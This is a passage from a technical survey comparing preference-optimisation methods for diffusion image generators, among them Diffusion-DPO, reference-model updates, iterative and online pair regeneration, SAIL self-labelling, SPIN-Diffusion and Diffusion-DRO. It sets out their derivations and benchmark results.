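DPO-C&M, the simple version of *SIPO*, raises PickScore by 0.60 points over Diffusion-DPO, compared with 0.71 for *SIPO* itself, and ImageReward hardly changes. The pattern is similar for the video generator CogVideoX-2B. After 1,000 steps, ordinary Diffusion-DPO had lowered its benchmark score from 80.9 to 67.3, while DPO-C&M had raised it to 81.5 and *SIPO* to 81.7.

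Most of the weights' benefit therefore seems to come from reducing the influence of timesteps where the image is nearly clean. The weights probably don't correct for where the images came from, because they depend strongly on the noise level and compare the policy with a noised copy of the same stored picture. On the FLUX and DALL·E 3 pairs, they prevented the damage but brought no clear improvement. Even ideal weights couldn't make up for kinds of pictures missing from the data, because weights only change how much the existing pairs count.

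Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, uses the policy's own samples to deal with missing data. It keeps the old pairs and the DPO loss but adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty measured on fresh output from the policy, which needs no labels. In the bicycle example, the penalty would favour the policy that leaves C at 20% over the one that draws it 90% of the time. On a text summarisation task, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO, and it stayed closer to the reference model. A drawback for image generators is that they would have to produce pictures throughout training.

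### Moving the reference model

Another remedy is to keep the pairs but update the reference model. Kang and colleagues replace it with the current policy every 32, 64 or 128 training steps. The two models are then identical, so every margin returns to 0 and every gradient weight to 0.5. Pairs that had almost stopped contributing to training contribute again, and the policy can move further from its starting point.

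Updating the reference model frequently can also ruin the policy. Each update makes the current policy the new reference, so any damage to the policy carries over. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how far the reference model has moved from the original by comparing the two models' denoising errors on some of the preferred images, and they stop updating once the difference exceeds a threshold. Without this limit, updating every 32 steps made SD1.5 much worse.

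They combined the updates with two changes that strengthen training at noisy timesteps. The table gives the trained SD1.5's win rate over the original model on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, averaged over five automatic judges.

| Training with Diffusion-DPO | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen reference model | 69.4% |
| Frozen, noisy timesteps drawn more often | 67.8% |
| Updated reference model | 76.8% |
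| Updated, noisy timesteps drawn more often | 77.0% |
| Updated, with both timestep changes | 78.8% |

The updates alone add 7.4 points and bring Diffusion-DPO level with SFT. The full method beats SFT by two points on these prompts and by six points on PartiPrompts. On SDXL, its average win rate is 69.3%, compared with 65.1% for the released Diffusion-DPO model.

It is unclear why updating the reference model helps so much. Reducing $\beta$ to a fifth of its value also weakens the constraint from the reference model and slows the fall in gradient weights, but it added only 0.1 points. Resetting the reference model to the original whenever it had moved too far added 0.2 points. The images in the pairs stayed the same throughout, so at least some of Diffusion-DPO's weakness on Pick-a-Pic comes from the training procedure rather than the age of the images.

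### The missing reward model

Iterative DPO, which regenerates the pairs from the policy after each round, usually does better than training on a fixed dataset. The common explanation is that fresh pairs remove the distribution shift. But iterative training also uses a separate reward model to label the new pairs, which ordinary DPO doesn't, so the reward model may account for some of the improvement.

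In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied this second difference in a controlled experiment with language models. Both methods started with the same pairs and the same 2.8-billion-parameter model. For iterative DPO, they trained a copy of that model on those pairs as a reward model, so the method used no outside preference data. In each of three rounds, the policy generated eight answers per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst.

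They then tested a third method, DP3O, which uses the reward model but keeps the original pairs instead of generating new answers. It trains the policy on a mixture of the original labels and the reward model's probabilities. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of only 60%, training pushes the two answers apart less strongly.

| Method | New answers | Separate reward model | Average win rate |
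|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 63.3% |
| DP3O | No | Yes | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.7% |

DP3O closes half of the gap without any new answers, so distribution shift can't be the whole explanation. The other half may come from the new answers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, or from choosing the best and worst of eight. It could also reflect what DP3O fails to transfer from the reward model, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributes.

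The reward model was more accurate on new answers than the DPO policy's implicit reward, although both were trained on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's simpler output, a single score per answer. The implicit reward adds up log-ratios for every word, which gives it more freedom to memorise. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward memorised the labels and the reward model could not.

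Image models show a similar contrast, though the figures come from separate studies. Kang and colleagues tested the released Diffusion-DPO model on 5,000 validation pairs from Pick-a-Pic, and its implicit reward scored the preferred image higher in only 48% of them. The reward model that Ma and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic was right on 70.6% of its held-out pairs. The true difference may be smaller, because the two models are different networks and a single noisy copy of an image gives only a rough estimate of the implicit reward. But the 5,000 validation pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so a change in image source can't explain the implicit reward's low accuracy.

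However, a separate reward model depends on the quality of its labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11%, compared with 38% for DPO and 40% for DP3O. Each round of training on the reward model's mistakes made the policy worse.

New labels alone can make a large difference, as the majority-vote relabelling of Pick-a-Pic showed. An experiment that measures the value of new images should therefore label the old images with the same reward model as the new ones.

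## Regenerating pairs from the current model

A team can keep its training pairs close to what the current model generates by using that model to make the images. The model generates several images for each prompt, and a judge picks the best and the worst as a pair. The judge can be a reward model, a person or the model itself. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which generates the images for the next set.

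### The loop

VeRL-Omni's *Diffusion-DPO* (2026), a manual page for an open-source training library, describes the usual procedure:

1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Generate $K$ images for each prompt with the current policy, starting from different random noise.
3. Score all the images.
4. For each prompt, keep the highest-scoring image as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
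5. Add the same noise to both images at the same timestep, and compute the errors of the policy and the reference model.
6. Update the policy with the Diffusion-DPO loss and return to step 1.

The library's example trains the image generator Qwen-Image to write legible words. For each prompt, it generates 16 images with 35 denoising steps each, and a vision-language model reads the words in them. The training makes 300 updates.

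Online DPO runs this loop at every training step. Iterative DPO generates pairs for thousands of prompts at once, trains on them for many steps, and then generates new ones. Some methods fall in between, such as the online runs in *Flow-GRPO* (2025), which generate images with a copy of the policy refreshed every 40 steps.

The version that needs the least compute makes a single batch of pairs before training. *NextStep-1* (2025) does this for the image generator of the same name, sampling 16 candidates per prompt from the model after SFT. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses a similar approach for language models and notes that a team can mix such a batch with existing off-policy pairs.

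Generating the images takes most of the computation. Eight images with ten denoising steps each require 80 forward passes through the network, or 160 with classifier-free guidance. Training on the resulting pair takes the equivalent of about eight forward passes, if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one. Iterative DPO saves computation only if it trains on each pair more than once or makes fewer pairs.

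### How far the policy can move

A team that regenerates its pairs must also decide whether to update the reference model. VeRL-Omni keeps it frozen, while other methods replace it with the previous policy.

For a fixed score $r$, the best policy is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. If the original model remains the reference, new pairs don't change this target. They only change the images on which training measures the loss. If the previous policy becomes the reference, each round multiplies by the exponential again. After $k$ rounds,

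$$p_k(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{k-1}(x\mid c)\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; p_0(x\mid c)\,e^{k r/\beta}$$

Three rounds therefore have the same target as one round with a third of the original $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the original model is equally likely to produce two images whose scores differ by 1. The table shows how many times as likely the better image becomes compared with the worse one.

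| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Equal mixture of both | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Previous policy | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | none |

Diff.-NPO, the method of Hu and colleagues, mixes two references by using a weighted average of the original model's error and the previous policy's error in its loss. In their experiments on SD1.5, which all used fresh pairs, the ImageReward score was 0.69 with only the original model as the reference, 0.89 with equal weights, and 0.81 with eight-ninths of the weight on the previous policy.

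The table assumes that a judge sometimes prefers the lower-scoring image, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A reward model, however, always orders the same two images the same way, so no finite margin minimizes the loss. How far the policy moves in practice therefore depends partly on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

Li, Xu and colleagues update the reference model gradually with an exponential moving average. Each update moves its weights slightly toward the policy's. This avoids the sudden changes in the loss that a full replacement causes.

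### Reward models as the judge

Hu and colleagues compared newly generated pairs with existing ones on SD1.5, using both DPO and SFT. For the online runs, the policy generated eight images per prompt in ten denoising steps. PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor each ranked the eight images, and the average rank determined the best and the worst. The offline runs used Pick-a-Pic's images. The table gives win rates over the original SD1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, according to the same five scorers.

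| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 73.3% | 69.8% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| DPO, online | 77.4% | 82.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% | 73.4% |
| SFT, offline | 73.4% | 80.7% | 56.3% | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| SFT, online | 40.4% | 46.6% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 59.3% |

On all five measures, DPO does better with fresh images, while SFT does better with the old ones. DPO's gain ranges from 3 points on CLIP to 19 on ImageReward.

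The difference comes from how the two methods use the preferred image. Ten denoising steps are too few for a clean picture, so even the best of eight images is often rough, and SFT trains the policy to reproduce that roughness. DPO compares the two images in a pair, so the roughness they share largely cancels out, while one may still match the prompt better. Pick-a-Pic's preferred images are generally of higher quality, so they are better examples for SFT.

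Copying its own rough samples does more harm to SDXL, which makes better images to begin with. Its average win rate over the original SDXL was 43% after online SFT, which means training made it worse, and 74% after online DPO. *Flow-GRPO* also reports that ten-step images from SD3.5-Medium have visible colour shifts and blurred details. Its training method also relies on relative scores, and training was faster with these images because they took less time to generate.

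Offline SFT does worse than online DPO. It beats offline DPO on every measure except CLIP, although its lead on PickScore is only 0.1 points. Hu and colleagues write more generally that offline SFT still does worse than preference optimisation.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from new images, because the labels changed too. People labelled the offline pairs, while the five scorers labelled the online ones and then scored the results. In an earlier experiment, relabelling Pick-a-Pic's old images with reward models doubled SD1.5's ImageReward score, so part of the 19-point gain probably comes from the new labels.

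*Flow-GRPO* reports a better-controlled comparison on SD3.5-Medium. In both its online and offline DPO runs, a model generates a group of images at each step, and the highest- and lowest-reward images become the pair. The offline run always uses the original model, while the online run uses a regularly refreshed copy of the policy. Online DPO did better, which is good evidence that keeping the images up to date helps. But *Flow-GRPO* shows the results only as curves, without stating the size of the difference.

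Both DPO runs did worse than Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the rewards of all 24 images in a group. Choosing only the best and worst images for a DPO pair discards the other 22, although the policy has already used computation to generate them.

### Keeping repeated training stable

In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how iterative Diffusion-DPO can fail. They train diffusion models that control robots, so their samples are movements instead of images. They compared their method with others, including Diffusion-DPO, which they found unstable when they collected new pairs after each round. The model could lower the loss just by getting worse at denoising the rejected samples, as Fu and colleagues had seen with images.

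Their main remedy limits how much the rejected sample can add to the margin. With $\Delta$ as before, the policy's error minus the reference model's, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[-\Delta(x^w) + \min(\Delta(x^l),\,\kappa)\big]\Big) + \lambda\,h\big(\max(\Delta(x^l)-\kappa,\,0)\big)$$

where $\kappa = 0.02$, $\lambda = 1$ and $h$ is a smooth penalty. Once the policy's error on the rejected sample is 0.02 above the reference model's, a further increase no longer improves the margin, and the penalty pushes the error back down.

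These settings wouldn't work unchanged for images. Rho and colleagues use $\beta = 1$, so the rejected sample can add at most 0.02 to the margin, and the gradient weight hardly falls. With the constant of 2000 from the first section, the weight is close to zero long before the errors differ by 0.02, so the limit would rarely have an effect.

Rho and colleagues also made four other changes:

- The previous policy serves as the reference model in each round.
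- Training draws on stored samples from recent rounds, up to 40 preferred and 50 rejected, and pairs them at random.
- Gradient clipping limits the size of each update.
- A running average smooths the policy's weights.

Random pairing is reasonable here because all the movements are attempts at the same task. Both images in a pair would have to come from the same prompt, since a rejected image from another prompt is too easy to recognise.

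Rho and colleagues report that these changes made training much more stable, but they don't test each one separately. Even with the changes, Diffusion-DPO altered the robots' behaviour less than the team's own method did in all three tasks that required new behaviour.

*Flow-GRPO* tested several values of $\beta$ for online DPO, and training collapsed when $\beta$ was very small. Published values range from 100 in VeRL-Omni's Qwen-Image example to 5,000 in Hu and colleagues' experiments, although the two losses scale $\beta$ slightly differently.

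### People as the judge

People can also label the policy's own images, as in the original DPO recipe for text, and some developers of large generators do this. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), when a prompt had no reference image, annotators picked the best and worst of several images the model had made for it from different random seeds.

The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), which covers another generator, describes using scores instead. Annotators scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5. Images with a 4 or 5 could be preferred, those with a 1 or 2 could be rejected, and the team discarded those with a 3. Scores of 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 would allow up to six pairs. If all six images scored 4 or 5, there would be no pairs.

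This method guarantees that the preferred image is good and the rejected one is bad. By contrast, picking the best and worst images always gives a pair, even when all the images are poor or barely differ. However, with this method annotators spend time on prompts that produce no pairs.

Both reports are developers' accounts of building a product, so they don't compare these pairs with older ones. The LongCat-Image team reports that DPO significantly reduced the rate of bad images but gives no figures. Qwen-Image's GenEval score rose from 87% to 91% after its reinforcement learning stage, but that stage used GRPO as well as DPO.

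Human labels are practical for iterative DPO but much less so for online DPO. Hu and colleagues used 2,048 pairs per update, each chosen from eight images. Finding the best and worst of eight by comparing two at a time takes ten comparisons. At 5.7 seconds per comparison, the faster of the two annotation speeds in the HPDv3 examples, one person would need about 32 hours to label a single update. Choosing from a grid of all eight images would be faster, but training would still have to wait for people at every update.

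A team can instead collect labels once per round. The LongCat-Image developers tried several rounds of DPO and a rule that uses gradient size to skip suspect pairs, but their report doesn't show how much either helped.

### The policy as its own judge: SAIL

A policy trained on some human pairs can use its implicit reward to rank new images. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, use this to reduce the need for human labels. They start with 50,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, about 6% of the dataset, and train the original model on them with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Each later round has four steps:

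1. The current policy generates eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts.
2. It ranks the images by implicit reward and keeps the best and the worst.
3. The new pairs are mixed with some of the 50,000 human pairs, at a stated ratio of 0.25.
4. Diffusion-DPO trains the policy on the mixture, with the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.

In step 2, the original model is the reference for the implicit reward. Using the policy from the start of the round as the reference would make every reward zero, because that policy is also the model doing the ranking.

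A reward estimated from one noisy copy of an image is unreliable, so He and colleagues average the reward over ten random draws of the timestep and noise. This reduces the random error by a factor of about three. It takes 160 network passes per prompt, since both models must denoise each of the eight images ten times. Generating the images takes 400 denoising steps on SD1.5.

He and colleagues ran three rounds on SD1.5 and two on SDXL. The table gives scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic validation prompts.

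| Model and training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, no training | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| 50,000 human pairs | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 0.8 million human pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
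| SDXL, no training | 22.13 | 0.689 | 6.04 | 26.80 |
| 50,000 human pairs | 22.40 | 0.871 | 6.04 | 27.08 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 22.53 | 0.936 | 6.08 | 27.21 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 6.16 | 27.32 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 0.8 million human pairs | 22.59 | 0.934 | 6.02 | 27.27 |

*SAIL*'s results are impressive for so few human labels, but they don't support its claim to consistently outperform the best existing methods. On both models, SAIL ends above Diffusion-DPO on three scores and below it on PickScore. On SD1.5, SPO, which scores images during denoising with a separate reward model, beats SAIL on PickScore (21.20) and the aesthetic score (5.68), and ties with it on HPSv2.

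The scores also don't rise in every round. SDXL's PickScore falls slightly in round 2. On PartiPrompts, SD1.5 had a PickScore of 21.37 before training, 21.48 after training on the human pairs, and 21.54, 21.62 and 21.61 after the three SAIL rounds. Its ImageReward scores at the same stages were 0.118, 0.195, 0.266, 0.320 and 0.307. The aesthetic score and HPSv2 rose each time. The PartiPrompts results include no other preference-trained model, so they can't show that SAIL is better than the alternatives on those prompts.

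SAIL can also improve a model already trained on a full set of human pairs. It was applied for two rounds to the SD1.5 Diffusion-DPO model trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2. The first round raised ImageReward from 0.206 to 0.276 and PickScore from 21.07 to 21.16, and the second raised them to 0.430 and 21.27.

It is surprising that the policy's own labels help this much, because Kang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the released Diffusion-DPO model predicted human choices no better than chance. Averaging over ten draws should make SAIL's labels more reliable, and the best and worst of eight images should be easier to order than a typical human pair. But He and colleagues also tried pairs of randomly chosen images, which kept about 80% of the first round's gain in ImageReward. These pairs kept less than a fifth of the gain in HPSv2, so choosing the best and worst matters by that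 measure.

Some of the gain may come from the reference-model update and extra training steps in each SAIL round rather than from the new labels. When Kang and colleagues updated the reference model while training on the old Pick-a-Pic pairs, SD1.5's average win rate rose by seven points. The published SAIL experiments don't include a run that keeps training on the 50,000 human pairs with the same steps and reference updates but no new images.

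Another experiment on SD1.5 compared one round of self-labelling with SAIL to one round in which an aesthetic predictor chose the pairs. Training on the predictor's pairs raised the aesthetic score to 5.53, compared with 5.46 for SAIL, but it slightly lowered HPSv2, to 26.35, while SAIL raised it to 26.49. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a better test would use several reward models, as Hu and colleagues did.

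### When the samples become too similar

Fresh pairs are informative only if the images for a prompt differ in quality. If the scores of a policy's images are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the average gap between the best and worst of eight is $2.85s$. When $s = 1$, people would prefer the higher-scoring image 95% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If training reduces $s$ to 0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.71 and they would prefer it only 67% of the time.

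Generating sixteen images per prompt instead of eight doubles the compute but widens the average reward gap by only 24%. VeRL-Omni's online trainer keeps even near-ties, because it checks only that the preferred image's reward isn't lower than the rejected one's. A minimum gap would remove these pairs, but fewer prompts would meet it as the images became more alike.

The same problem affects skills that the model has almost mastered or hardly begun to learn. Suppose a policy draws the right number of dogs with probability $q$. The chance that eight images include both a right and a wrong count is

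$$1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$$

If the current model draws the right number of objects with probability $q$, the chance that eight independent samples for a prompt include both a correct and an incorrect image is $1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8$. This is 99% for $q = 0.5$, but only 34% for $q = 0.05$ or $q = 0.95$, and 8% for $q = 0.01$. A model that almost never draws the right number of objects will therefore rarely produce a pair that can train it to do so. Pairs from a better generator don't have this limitation.

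Repeated rounds of sampling and training can sometimes teach a model behaviour that it rarely produced at first. Rho and colleagues argue that small improvements can build on each other, because each round makes new behaviour likely enough to appear in the next set of samples. With their own method, this worked better when the original model's behaviour was more varied. They trained two versions of a robot controller on demonstrations that lifted a bowl to an average of 15 cm, and then rewarded higher lifts. The version trained on lifts of 12.5 to 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm and still succeeded at the task more than 85% of the time. The version trained on lifts of 14 to 16 cm reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to around 50%.

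Self-labelling can reduce variety quickly. The implicit reward is highest for images that best match the changes training has already made, so using it to pick winners reinforces those changes. When He and colleagues left out the human pairs, images from different random seeds began to look alike, while the policy's own preference scores for its pairs rose above 90%. The policy also became worse at judging images.

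Mixing in the human pairs reduced these problems. In round 2 on SD1.5, PickScore was 20.95 with the human pairs and 20.86 without them, slightly below round 1's 20.89. He and colleagues call this a significant drop, but ImageReward and HPSv2 scores still rose without the human pairs, though by less than with them. The effect might grow over more rounds, but they tested it for only one.

### Errors that return every round

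A judge's mistakes can also build up over rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that a policy trained on wrong labels often becomes the next reference model, so its errors become part of the next objective. If the judge's score is $r + b$, where $b$ is a bias that stays the same in every round, such as a preference for vivid colours, then the exponent in the formula for repeated rounds is $k(r+b)/\beta$ after $k$ rounds. The bias therefore grows as fast as the preference that training is meant to teach. Independent random errors grow only with the square root of $k$ because they partly cancel.

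Keeping the original model as the reference stops this build-up, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors, so reward hacking remains possible. When the policy labels its own images, its mistakes can also make the next set of labels worse.

More rounds are not always better. *POET* (2025) used iterative DPO to train a language model that rewrites prompts for an image generator, with several reward models comparing the resulting images. Results improved for six rounds, then image quality and aesthetics declined. The image generator never changed, so a loss of variety in the generator can't explain the decline.

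A team can watch for this by having people compare a few hundred images from each new policy with images from the previous one. This takes far fewer labels than having people label every training pair, and it doesn't depend on the judge that chose the pairs.

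## Trusted images against the model's own output

The methods for regenerating pairs all need a judge, whose errors can recur in every round. Self-play needs no judge because the preference is fixed in advance. The preferred image comes from a collection the team trusts, and the rejected image is the model's own attempt at the same prompt. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design for image generators as SPIN-Diffusion. It adapts the method from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), where a language model learns to prefer the answers in an SFT dataset to its own.

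In each round, the current model generates an image for every prompt in the collection, which becomes the rejected image in a pair. The model is then trained with the version that made the images as the reference, and the trained model starts the next round. SAIL also uses the previous version as the reference, but its new pairs contain only the policy's own images. The name SPIN doesn't always refer to this procedure. Hu and colleagues describe their SPIN baseline as comparing samples from the current model with samples from a previous one, and they don't mention a trusted collection.

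Yuan and colleagues designed the method for datasets with only one image per prompt, which are common in online communities and which ordinary DPO can't use.

### From a game to the Diffusion-DPO loss

The derivation treats each round as a game between two players. Let $p_k$ be the model at the start of the round, $x$ a trusted image and $x'$ an image from $p_k$.

1. The first player is a scoring function $f(c,x)$. Training minimises the average of $\ell\big(f(c,x)-f(c,x')\big)$, where $\ell$ is any decreasing convex function, so that trusted images score higher than generated ones.
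2. The second player is a generator $p$ that maximises its average score, minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p_k$. This is the RLHF problem from the first section, and its solution is $p \propto p_k\,e^{f/\beta}$.
3. Yuan and colleagues restrict the scoring function to the form $f = \beta\log(p_\theta/p_k)$. Putting this into the solution gives $p = p_\theta$, so training the scoring function also produces the next generator.

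With the logistic function $\ell(u) = \log(1+e^{-u}) = -\log\sigma(u)$, the loss in step 1 becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_k(x\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x'\mid c)}{p_k(x'\mid c)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss, with the trusted image preferred and the previous version as the reference model.

For a diffusion model, Yuan and colleagues apply the same argument to the whole sequence of noisy states. The exact objective would require storing every intermediate image, so they make two approximations. They use one random timestep instead of the sum over all of them, which gives an upper bound on the loss. They also replace the states that the model passed through with fresh noise added to its finished image. The result is the Diffusion-DPO loss, apart from a weight that depends on the timestep:

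$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-B\,[\Delta_k(x) - \Delta_k(x')]\big)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the policy's denoising error minus that of the previous version.

### Matching and pushing

As in any Diffusion-DPO run, the gradient is a weight times the difference of two SFT gradients. The "matching" term lowers the policy's error on the trusted image, and the "pushing" term raises its error on the previous version's image.

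In the version that uses the model's actual intermediate states, the pushing part compares the policy's prediction with that of the model from the previous round. The two are identical at the start of a round, so this part has zero gradient and the first update is the same as in SFT. Once the policy changes, the pushing part rewards moving further from the old predictions whether or not the picture improves, so only the matching part moves the policy toward good images. If fresh noise is added to the finished images instead, the pushing part can have an effect from the first step, because the model's predictions don't perfectly fit its own finished images.

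### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem in the SPIN-Diffusion paper shows that if SFT on the trusted images could still lower the model's denoising loss, then for a suitable loss constant, the model isn't at the minimum of the self-play loss. With such a constant, self-play therefore won't stop at a point that SFT could improve. The proof relies on the constant being small enough, and the theorem doesn't establish that the values used in the experiments, 2000 and 5000, are.

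According to the second theorem, a model that matches the distribution of the trusted images already minimizes the loss, so another round of training needn't change it. In the proof, trusted and generated images have the same distribution, so a margin of $u$ is as likely as one of $-u$. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(-u)$ is at least $\ell(0)$, which is the loss of the unchanged model.

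Neither theorem shows whether training will reach this point, how many rounds that would take, or whether each round improves the images. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SFT can't improve on the final model. This is true of the denoising loss on the trusted images, at a stopping point that their three short rounds probably didn't reach. It doesn't show which images people would prefer.

### Results by round

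Yuan and colleagues trained SD1.5 for 50 steps in the first round, 500 in the second and 200 in the third. The table gives average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, using the best of five images for each. A later section examines that choice.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 0.270 | 0.82 | 5.77 |
| SFT on the trusted images | 21.45 | 0.275 | 1.11 | 5.95 |
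| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 21.59 | 0.272 | 0.96 | 5.86 |
| Diffusion-DPO, their own run | 21.89 | 0.275 | 1.05 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 0.273 | 1.01 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 0.275 | 1.11 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 0.276 | 1.12 | 6.25 |

More than half of the gain in PickScore comes in the first round, and the third adds almost nothing. But the learning rate in the third round was 400 times smaller than before, so this doesn't show that self-play had reached its limit.

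The final model beat the original SD1.5 on 87.0% of prompts by PickScore and 93.8% by aesthetic score, though the paper's introduction gives 79.8% and 88.4%. The comparison with the team's own Diffusion-DPO model is harder to pass:

| Win rate over their own Diffusion-DPO model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.8% | 48.2% | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 37.2% | 35.6% | 40.6% | 74.8% |
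| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 56.8% | 49.0% | 52.6% | 86.6% |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 62.4% | 56.2% | 55.8% | 86.8% |

The clearest advantage is on the aesthetic score, which is also the metric that least reliably matches people's choices. On a sample of Pick-a-Pic training pairs for 500 prompts, Yuan and colleagues found that the image people preferred had the higher aesthetic score only 52% of the time, compared with 74% for PickScore. The Diffusion-DPO model was also trained for only 350 steps, compared with a total of 550 in the first two self-play rounds at the same learning rate.

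On other prompts, the model has a large lead only in aesthetic score. On the HPDv2 prompts, the final model had an aesthetic score of 6.34, compared with 6.04 for SFT and 6.03 for the released Diffusion-DPO model, but its ImageReward score of 1.13 was slightly below both of theirs. On PartiPrompts, the second-round model had an ImageReward score of 1.08, compared with 1.16 for SFT and 1.15 for Diffusion-DPO.

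Starting a new round seems to matter. When Yuan and colleagues kept training against the original SD1.5 and its images, PickScore and HPSv2 began to fall, while a second round with new images raised them. But a new round replaces both the rejected images and the reference model. Kang and colleagues found that updating the reference model can help even with old images, so the new images may not explain the whole improvement.

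### People still chose the images

The trusted images in SPIN-Diffusion were the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic. The method ignores the rejected image in each human-labelled pair, so Yuan and colleagues accurately present it as independent of "paired human preference data". It still depends on human preferences, because people chose the trusted images.

Other generators made these images, and many are better than SD1.5's own. Part of the improvement may therefore come from imitating stronger models, regardless of which images people chose. The published experiments don't include a control that uses Pick-a-Pic's rejected images as the trusted ones. If SD1.5 improved almost as much with those images, the human choices would have contributed little.

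A team could instead use a reward model to choose the trusted images, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. Human judgments would then influence the choice only through the reward model's training.

### Diffusion-DRO: 500 images and fresh samples

Wu and colleagues took this approach in Diffusion-DRO, which they developed partly because the separate rounds of SPIN-Diffusion need careful tuning. They scored about a million images from Pick-a-Pic v2 with HPSv2 and kept only the top 500 as trusted images. The policy generates new samples throughout training, so training isn't divided into rounds.

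Diffusion-DRO also removes the sigmoid. With $x$ a trusted image and $x'$ a sample from the policy, its loss is

$$\max\big(m,\;\Delta(x) - \Delta(x')\big), \qquad m = -0.001$$

The reference model is the original SD1.5. For $x'$, training uses a partly denoised state from the policy's own generation, with the policy's noise prediction as the target. A pair keeps its full weight until the difference falls to −0.001, then stops contributing. Diffusion-DPO with $B = 2000$ would have reduced the weight from 0.5 to 0.12 by that point.

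The table shows how often Diffusion-DRO won on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts when each model was represented by the image with the median PickScore among its five. HPSv2 is missing because it was used to select the training images.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic score | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 87.8% | 85.2% | 48.4% | 88.6% |
| SFT on the same 500 images | 71.2% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 57.8% |
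| SPIN-Diffusion | 56.2% | 64.8% | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 78.4% | 83.2% | 41.4% | 84.2% |
| Diffusion-DPO after that SFT | 64.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Most of Diffusion-DRO's gain comes from the 500 images. SFT on them raised SD1.5's ImageReward score from 0.18 to 0.76, and Diffusion-DRO reached 0.85. SFT accounts for two-thirds of the PickScore gain. The comparison with SPIN-Diffusion is therefore mainly between two sets of trusted images, because SPIN-Diffusion used Pick-a-Pic's preferred images without this strict selection.

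Wu and colleagues also rescored the released SPIN-Diffusion model. Its PickScore was 21.40, compared with 21.00 for the released Diffusion-DPO model and 20.68 for SD1.5. The lead of 0.40 over Diffusion-DPO is almost the same as in the original paper, so it doesn't depend on one team's evaluation.

In a human study with 60 prompts per comparison, most raters preferred Diffusion-DRO to SD1.5 on 75% of prompts. Diffusion-DRO also beat Diffusion-DPO applied after SFT on 34 of 60 prompts, which could easily be chance. The study didn't include SPIN-Diffusion or SFT alone.

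The ablations vary the trusted images but not the loss. Diffusion-DRO beat SFT on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score at every set size tested, and the CLIP score rose as the set grew. Selecting the 500 images with PickScore instead of HPSv2 raised the final PickScore from 21.52 to 21.76 and slightly lowered HPSv2, while ImageReward hardly changed. The choice of selector therefore has some effect on the scores, but the gains aren't limited to the metric used to select the images.

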